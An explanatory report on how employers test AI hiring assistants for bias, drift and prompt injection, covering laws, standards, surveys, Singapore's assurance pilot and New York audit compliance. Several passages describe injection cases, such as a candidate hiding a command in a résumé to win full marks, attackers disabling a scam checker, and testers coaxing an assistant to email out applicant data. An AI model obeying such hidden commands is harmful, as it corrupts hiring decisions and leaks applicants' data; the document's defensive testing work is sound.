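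A test plan for prompt injection that lists particular attacks will go out of date. It would be better to specify the testers' effort, for instance two weeks of adaptive testing by people who have broken a comparable system.

### Voluntary frameworks

Employers not covered by these laws often use voluntary guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations evaluate fairness and security, and monitor systems in use. A companion profile for generative AI, published in 2024, describes direct and indirect prompt injection and recommends red teaming, but doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed.

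ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Certification shows that the organisation has a process for assessing how its systems affect people, but it does not show that a particular assistant treats men and women alike. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting those assessments.

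The most specific advice on prompt injection comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. Its separate list for agents, released in December 2025, begins with *agent goal hijack*, in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do. Both lists describe attacks and defences in enough detail for an employer to write test scenarios, but neither gives an acceptable attack success rate.

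### Where the duties lack a method

The table compares the documents. "Own" means that the organisation chooses its own threshold.

| Document | Bias | Drift | Prompt injection | Test specified? | Threshold set? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes | Yes | Attacks in general | Duty to test, no method | Own | Binding for hiring from 2 December 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Sex, race and ethnicity | Annual audit only | No | Impact ratios | No | Binding |
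| Colorado SB 26-189 | No test, existing liability stays | Notice of updates | No | No | No | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Executive order, April 2025 | Reduces enforcement | No | No | No | No | Binds federal agencies |
| EEOC guidelines | Yes | No | No | Impact ratio | 0.8, as a guide | Guidance, withdrawal under way |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Not by name | Yes | Excludes generative AI | Types of test | Own | Guidance |
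| FDA guidance on change plans | In part | Planned changes | No | Manufacturer proposes | Manufacturer proposes | Guidance, but the FDA must authorise each plan |
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes | Security in general | Suggestions | Own | Voluntary |
| NIST generative AI profile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suggestions, including red teaming | Own | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Through impact assessment | Through monitoring | Security in general | No | Own | Voluntary, with certification |
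| ISO/IEC 42005 | Through impact assessment | Through reviews | Not by name | Steps of an assessment | No | Voluntary |
| OWASP list for language models | Not a main topic | No | Ranked first | Suggestions | No | Voluntary |
| OWASP list for agents | Not a main topic | No | As goal hijack | Suggestions | No | Voluntary |

The methods are most specific for bias, where New York prescribes a formula and the EEOC's guidelines add a numerical threshold. Several documents require or recommend monitoring for drift, but none specifies how large a change in the assistant's scores should trigger a review, or how soon that review should follow.

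The gap is widest for prompt injection. A builder preparing for the EU's rules has to show that its system can resist attack, but nobody has specified how many attempts to count, whether the attacker should adapt or whether to switch the safeguards off during testing. Published attack success rates for one model range from 0.5% to 31.5%, so the builder could pick the lower figure, set a threshold of 1% and record a pass.

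### The dispute over fixed thresholds

One response would be to write numerical thresholds into law. Supporters can cite the EU's own statement in the omnibus that the lack of standards made compliance more burdensome than expected and risked different interpretations in different countries. A clear rule would be even more useful to a small employer without a statistician. Fixed thresholds also make results comparable and stop companies that assess themselves from choosing limits their products already meet. In New York, which sets no threshold, employers must publish ratios but do not have to stop using a tool, however low its ratio.

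Critics of fixed numerical thresholds say that one limit can't suit every use. American bank supervisors argue that a practice that works well at one bank may be inappropriate at another with different risks. Likewise, an assistant with an email tool needs a stricter limit on successful attacks than one without. Critics also fear that companies will work towards the threshold and stop thinking about the harm. Every model pymetrics released had met a fixed threshold, yet some still produced adverse impact in use.

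That example is weaker evidence against fixed thresholds than it seems, because the most likely fault was the choice of test group. A stricter limit, or one the company had chosen itself, might have missed the same gaps when applied to the same group. Without a rule on sample size, a fixed limit would also fail some fair systems by chance.

Standards could set the testing procedure before setting a numerical threshold, which is compatible with the best arguments on both sides. A standard for hiring systems could require separate results for each job, a test group drawn from real applicants and a confidence interval around each ratio. The builder would then choose a threshold, justify it by the potential harm and file it with a regulator before testing. Article 9 already requires thresholds to be defined in advance, so the pending European standards could add the other requirements without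 a change in the law.

A minimum impact ratio could stay in force for years, because applicants do not adapt to defeat a bias test. A maximum attack success rate would become outdated much sooner as attacks improve. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 would have met a 3% limit against the older version of Gray Swan's automated attacker but far exceeded it against the newer one. A regulator that set a fixed limit for prompt injection would also have to specify the attacker and keep replacing it with a better one.

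## What organisations do in practice: surveys, test pilots and compliance studies

Most rules let organisations choose which tests to run, so applicants' protection depends heavily on those choices. Surveys are the most common but least reliable evidence of what organisations do.

### What organisations say they test

Trustmarque, a British technology reseller, surveyed 507 senior IT decision-makers in the UK for its *AI Governance Report* (2025). According to its press release, 28% of organisations "apply bias detection during testing" and 22% test whether people can understand how a model reaches its results. The press release does not include the survey questions. Trustmarque sells testing services, so it benefits if readers conclude that most organisations test too little.

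HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* reports a survey of 101 quality and technology leaders at US companies, dated June 2026. It asked which methods they use to test AI systems:

| Method | Share using it |
|---|---|
| Developers or testers review a sample by hand | 73% |
| Existing test software, adapted for AI | 61% |
| Monitoring of servers and software, but not of the AI's behaviour | 59% |
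| Performance figures from the data science team | 53% |
| User feedback and incident reports after release | 49% |
| Occasional red teaming or adversarial testing | 26% |
| A dedicated AI testing platform | 24% |
| Outside audit | 14% |
| No checks on AI behaviour in production | 3% |

Having people read individual outputs, the most popular method, is poorly suited to finding bias. A recruiter who reads 50 of the assistant's rankings may notice an absurd one, but is unlikely to notice that the assistant shortlists 40% of men and 28% of women.

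HFS Research also asked what companies measure to judge the quality of AI systems in production. The most common answer was accuracy (88%), with 47% measuring bias and fairness and 46% measuring safety and resistance to attack. None of the listed answers covered change over time, so the question gives no figure for drift. HFS Research ran the survey with QualiZeal, which sells software testing, and advises companies short of testing staff to "close the gap or outsource it".

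In February 2026, ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, polled 681 professionals in Europe about control of AI systems rather than testing. It found that 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 21% thought it would take half an hour or less. A fifth did not know who would be accountable if the system caused harm. ISACA concluded that most organisations cannot say how fast they could stop a system, but an auditor may not know a procedure that the operations team knows. ISACA also sells training and credentials to the kind of professional it says organisations need.

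### Why the surveys disagree

Trustmarque's 28% and HFS Research's 47% are not directly comparable, because the surveys asked different people in different countries about different things. Trustmarque's figure concerns testing, whereas HFS Research asked about systems in production, and a company could check for bias every quarter after release without ever checking before it. If both samples had been random, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, although HFS Research's figure is imprecise. With 101 respondents, the true share could easily be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

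Answers can seem inconsistent even within one survey. HFS Research found that 46% of companies measured safety and adversarial robustness, but only 26% used red teaming or adversarial testing. Some companies may have been thinking of safety measures that don't involve attacks. The survey also described red teaming as ad hoc, so a company with a systematic programme might not have chosen that answer.

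Respondents may also have different systems in mind. Only 57% of the companies in the HFS Research survey had generative AI in production, but 88% said they measured accuracy in production, so many were probably thinking of older systems. A bank could truthfully say that it checks its credit model for bias even if nobody has tested its résumé assistant.

Even the sponsors' summaries can change what a figure means. Trustmarque's press release says 54% of organisations have minimal AI governance or none, while its download page, *AI Governance Index 2025 report* (2025), says 54% have no formal AI risk policies. An organisation with careful but informal reviews would fit only the second description.

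Comparisons within a survey are more useful than its individual percentages, because the same people answered about every item. The HFS Research results give good reason to think that companies check accuracy much more often than bias or security, but they do not measure how good those checks are.

### Singapore's test pilot

In Singapore, outside specialists tested real systems and published their methods. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations with systems built on language models. The systems included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and software for assessing job candidates.

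According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 16 of the 17 systems were already live, although seven of those were in a trial version or open to a limited group. The outside tests therefore came too late to inform the original release decision for most systems.

Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. Fifteen chose inaccuracy, five chose unfair bias and three chose security. No category covered drift, which received less attention than bias or prompt injection. Most of the systems served employees and had a person checking the output, which may explain why so few organisations worried about attackers. The tests were too short to observe drift, but the testers could have replayed older cases or saved a baseline.

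Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Ten projects simulated unusual situations and seven used red teaming. Ready-made benchmarks were less popular because these could not measure, for instance, whether a chatbot had answered correctly from a company's own documents. Testers usually used a language model to judge the results, and people often checked its judgements.

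The main difficulty was finding realistic test data, a problem in 13 of the 17 projects. Privacy and security rules restricted five projects, and slow or limited access to the system hampered five. In three, the same input produced different results on different runs.

Even specialists were confused about sample sizes. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI put the number at about 10,000, which would give a 63% chance of catching the failure.

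IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how these firms test, but not of how many faults they found or whether systems that passed worked well afterwards.

### A hiring tool and a scam checker

The system most like the résumé assistant belonged to Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company whose language model scores candidates' answers to an employer's top three interview questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes how the testing firm, Fairly AI, invented candidates of different sexes and races, gave them identical answers and compared their scores. Fairly AI required an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Because the scores varied from run to run, it repeated the test and calculated how many runs it needed.

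This is a correspondence test, for which 0.8 is a lenient limit. Suppose 50% of the male versions and 42% of the female versions score high enough for an interview. The ratio is 0.84, which passes, even though the versions differ only in the candidate's sex. Differences in qualifications may explain some gap between real applicants, but when the answers are identical, the ratio should be close to 1.

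Fairly AI left security out of the test because employers use the tool internally and it is "not externally exposed". But the tool is exposed to outsiders through the answers candidates write, and a candidate could include a command telling the model to award full marks.

Checkmate, which runs a service for checking suspicious messages and online claims, did treat outsiders' text as a threat. It worried that attackers could get the service to label a fraudulent message as genuine, or use prompt injection to disable it. Its system works in several steps, and the testing firm, Advai, studied what each step passed to the next to refine its attacks. Testers of the résumé assistant could do the same. If one step summarises the résumé and another scores the summary, a hidden command has to survive the first step to affect the score.

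### The sandbox that followed

In July 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) says projects last up to three months and end with a published case study. According to the foundation's own *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay confidential and regulators are not expected to certify the systems. An employer can therefore copy a participant's methods, but participation does not prove that a product passed.

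The programme's guidance has expanded. At the end of the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* listed four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and attacks through hostile prompts. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* now adds bias in decision-making but still does not list drift.

Security has become a bigger concern as AI systems gain access to tools. *AI Agents*, a summary from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), reports that a separate trial of AI agents by the Singapore government and Google identified indirect prompt injection as the most prominent cybersecurity risk. In the first pilot, only three of the 17 systems used a language model to direct an agent's work.

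### Searching for New York's missing audits

Singapore's participants volunteered, so they probably care more about testing than most organisations do. New York City's Local Law 144 also covers employers that would rather not test. It requires them to publish a yearly bias audit, so researchers can look for the published audits.

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (2024) gives the results, including two audits that emerged when the researchers later wrote to employers:

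| | Employers | Published audit found | Notice to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Some of the 373 may not have used such a tool at all. Others may have been unaware of the law, waiting for an auditor or keeping a finished audit private. The students may also have missed audits in obscure parts of a website, and they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

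Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which one applies. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

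Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits are below 0.8, but employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them. Not publishing can lead to a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive lawsuit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

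Selective publication can make audit results look better overall than they are. Suppose 40 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 18 of the 20 employers with a ratio of at least 0.8 publish their audits, but only two of the other 20 do, 90% of the published audits will meet that threshold, compared with 50% of all the audits.

A published audit may also leave questions unanswered. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), the auditor treated a model as though the law covered it but declined to say whether it did. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) presents an audit in which the vendor ran the tests itself, using gender and age data from 2025. It notes that customers' job descriptions and scoring criteria affect the output, so an employer would still have to test its own settings.

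### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

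The state auditors identified 17 potential violations among 32 companies. One company can have several, so the count does not show that 17 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published an audit, so the figures do not cover employers without one. The potential problems concerned matters such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data and how the company posted the results.

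The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. State auditors tested the complaints hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations, but it had rarely looked for them. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to investigate why there were so few complaints.

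Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and record why they think each one does or does not fall under the law, so that they can explain a missing audit.

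### An illustrative pre-release file

The file below is an illustration based on practices that organisations have reported. The limits in it are judgements, and another employer could reasonably choose different ones. Its structure broadly resembles that of *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the UK public sector that combines tests before release, approvals and later monitoring for drift.

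The employer receives 5,000 applications a year. It wants the assistant to rank candidates and email the successful ones. Before running any tests, it writes down these limits:

| Risk | Test | Sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The same résumé under a man's and a woman's name, then under names that suggest different races | 400 résumés for each comparison | The 95% confidence interval for the shortlisting gap stays within 5 percentage points either way |
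| Bias | Past applicants, separately for each job | About 300 from each group | 95% confidence that the impact ratio is above 0.8 |
| Drift | Backtest of the prompt and cut-off score on the latest year's applications | 400 that recruiters have judged | 95% confidence that the assistant agrees with recruiters more than 75% of the time |
| Drift | Baseline for the hosted model | The same 400 résumés, scored five times each, and a set of border inputs | None, since the results are for later comparison |
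| Prompt injection | Résumés scored with and without a hidden command | 300 attacks from 30 different families | No more than three successes |
| Prompt injection | Adaptive attempts to make the assistant email out an invented applicant's details | Two experienced testers for two weeks | No leak |

The first limit is much stricter than the four-fifths rule. In the earlier example, the assistant shortlisted 228 male versions and 214 female ones. The impact ratio is 0.94, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 6.2, so the assistant would fail the first limit.

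Allowing no successful hidden commands would be too strict for a test of this size. If the true success rate of these attacks were 0.2%, 300 independent attempts would still have a 45% chance of producing at least one success. With a limit of three successes, an assistant with that rate would almost always pass. The employer allows no leaks of applicants' data because a leak would do far more harm.

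Suppose the assistant meets every limit except the last, because the testers get it to leak the invented record on their ninth day. The employer can release the ranking function and withhold the email tool. For jobs with too few past applicants to test, recruiters still read every application and use the assistant's scores only as additional evidence.

A colleague who had no part in building the assistant signs the bias and drift results, and the head of security signs the injection results. The head of recruitment then makes the release decision and accepts the remaining risk in writing. This gives the assistant a single accountable owner, which 37% of companies in the HFS Research survey lacked for AI quality, because they either spread responsibility across teams or had nobody clearly accountable. The file also names someone who can switch the assistant off, and that person rehearses doing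 it within half an hour.

### What the employer leaves to monitoring

The employer can answer some questions only after real applicants arrive. Every quarter, it calculates impact ratios for each job, and recruiters judge 100 shortlisted and 100 rejected applications without seeing the scores. Every month, the employer calculates the population stability index and counts the files that the software could not read. A daily automatic check looks for changes in the hosted model.

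The employer also records how often recruiters interview candidates the assistant ranked low. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes an employer that did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to people with a "red" score. Without that record, an employer cannot tell whether recruiters use their own judgement or follow the ranking.

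### Events that require new tests

CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from a UK government digital office, describes testing as a continuing activity that should show whether a system "or any changes" are ready. The employer therefore decides in advance which changes require which tests:

| Event | Bias tests | Agreement with recruiters | Injection tests |
|---|---|---|---|
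| New hosted model, or an alarm that the model has changed | All | Yes, with a new baseline | All |
| New system prompt | All | Yes, with a new baseline | All |
| New kind of job | For that job | For that job | No |
| New tool or source of documents | If it can affect scores | If it can affect scores | All |
| New filter for hidden commands | All, since it may block some groups' résumés more often | Yes | All |
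| Population stability index above 0.1 | Impact ratios | On recent applications | No |
| A new kind of attack becomes public | No | No | That attack and variations on it |
| One year since the last full test | All | Yes | All |

A new model needs the full set because it can invalidate the bias and injection results together. Suppose the provider retires the version that the employer approved, and the employer tests its successor with the same prompt and the same résumés. These are invented results:

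| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with recruiters | 320 of 400 | 328 of 400 |
| Shortlists only the male version | 15 | 26 |
| Shortlists only the female version | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in favour of men, with 95% confidence interval | 0 points (−2.7 to 2.7) | 4.5 points (1.7 to 7.3) |
| Successful hidden commands | 1 of 300 | 14 of 300 |

The new model agrees with recruiters slightly more often but fails both the name test and the hidden-command test. The old results described only how the previous model scored text. A model's responses to names and hidden commands both depend on its training, so a provider that retrains it can change both at once. The employer could not have known from the old results whether the new model would do better or worse on the two tests.

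The employer can still reuse the test résumés, the recruiters' judgements and the limits from the file, and any restrictions written in ordinary code still apply.

Repeating the tests takes time. If a recruiter needs five minutes to judge an application, the original 400 judgements took about 33 hours, but the employer needs to repeat them only if the job has changed. Two security testers working for two weeks would spend about 160 hours, more than many of the Singapore projects took in total. A small employer could ask its recruitment software firm to run the injection tests once for all customers, then test its own prompt and jobs.

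If the employer has to suspend the assistant after an unannounced change, recruiters will have to read about 100 applications a week, which will take roughly eight hours.
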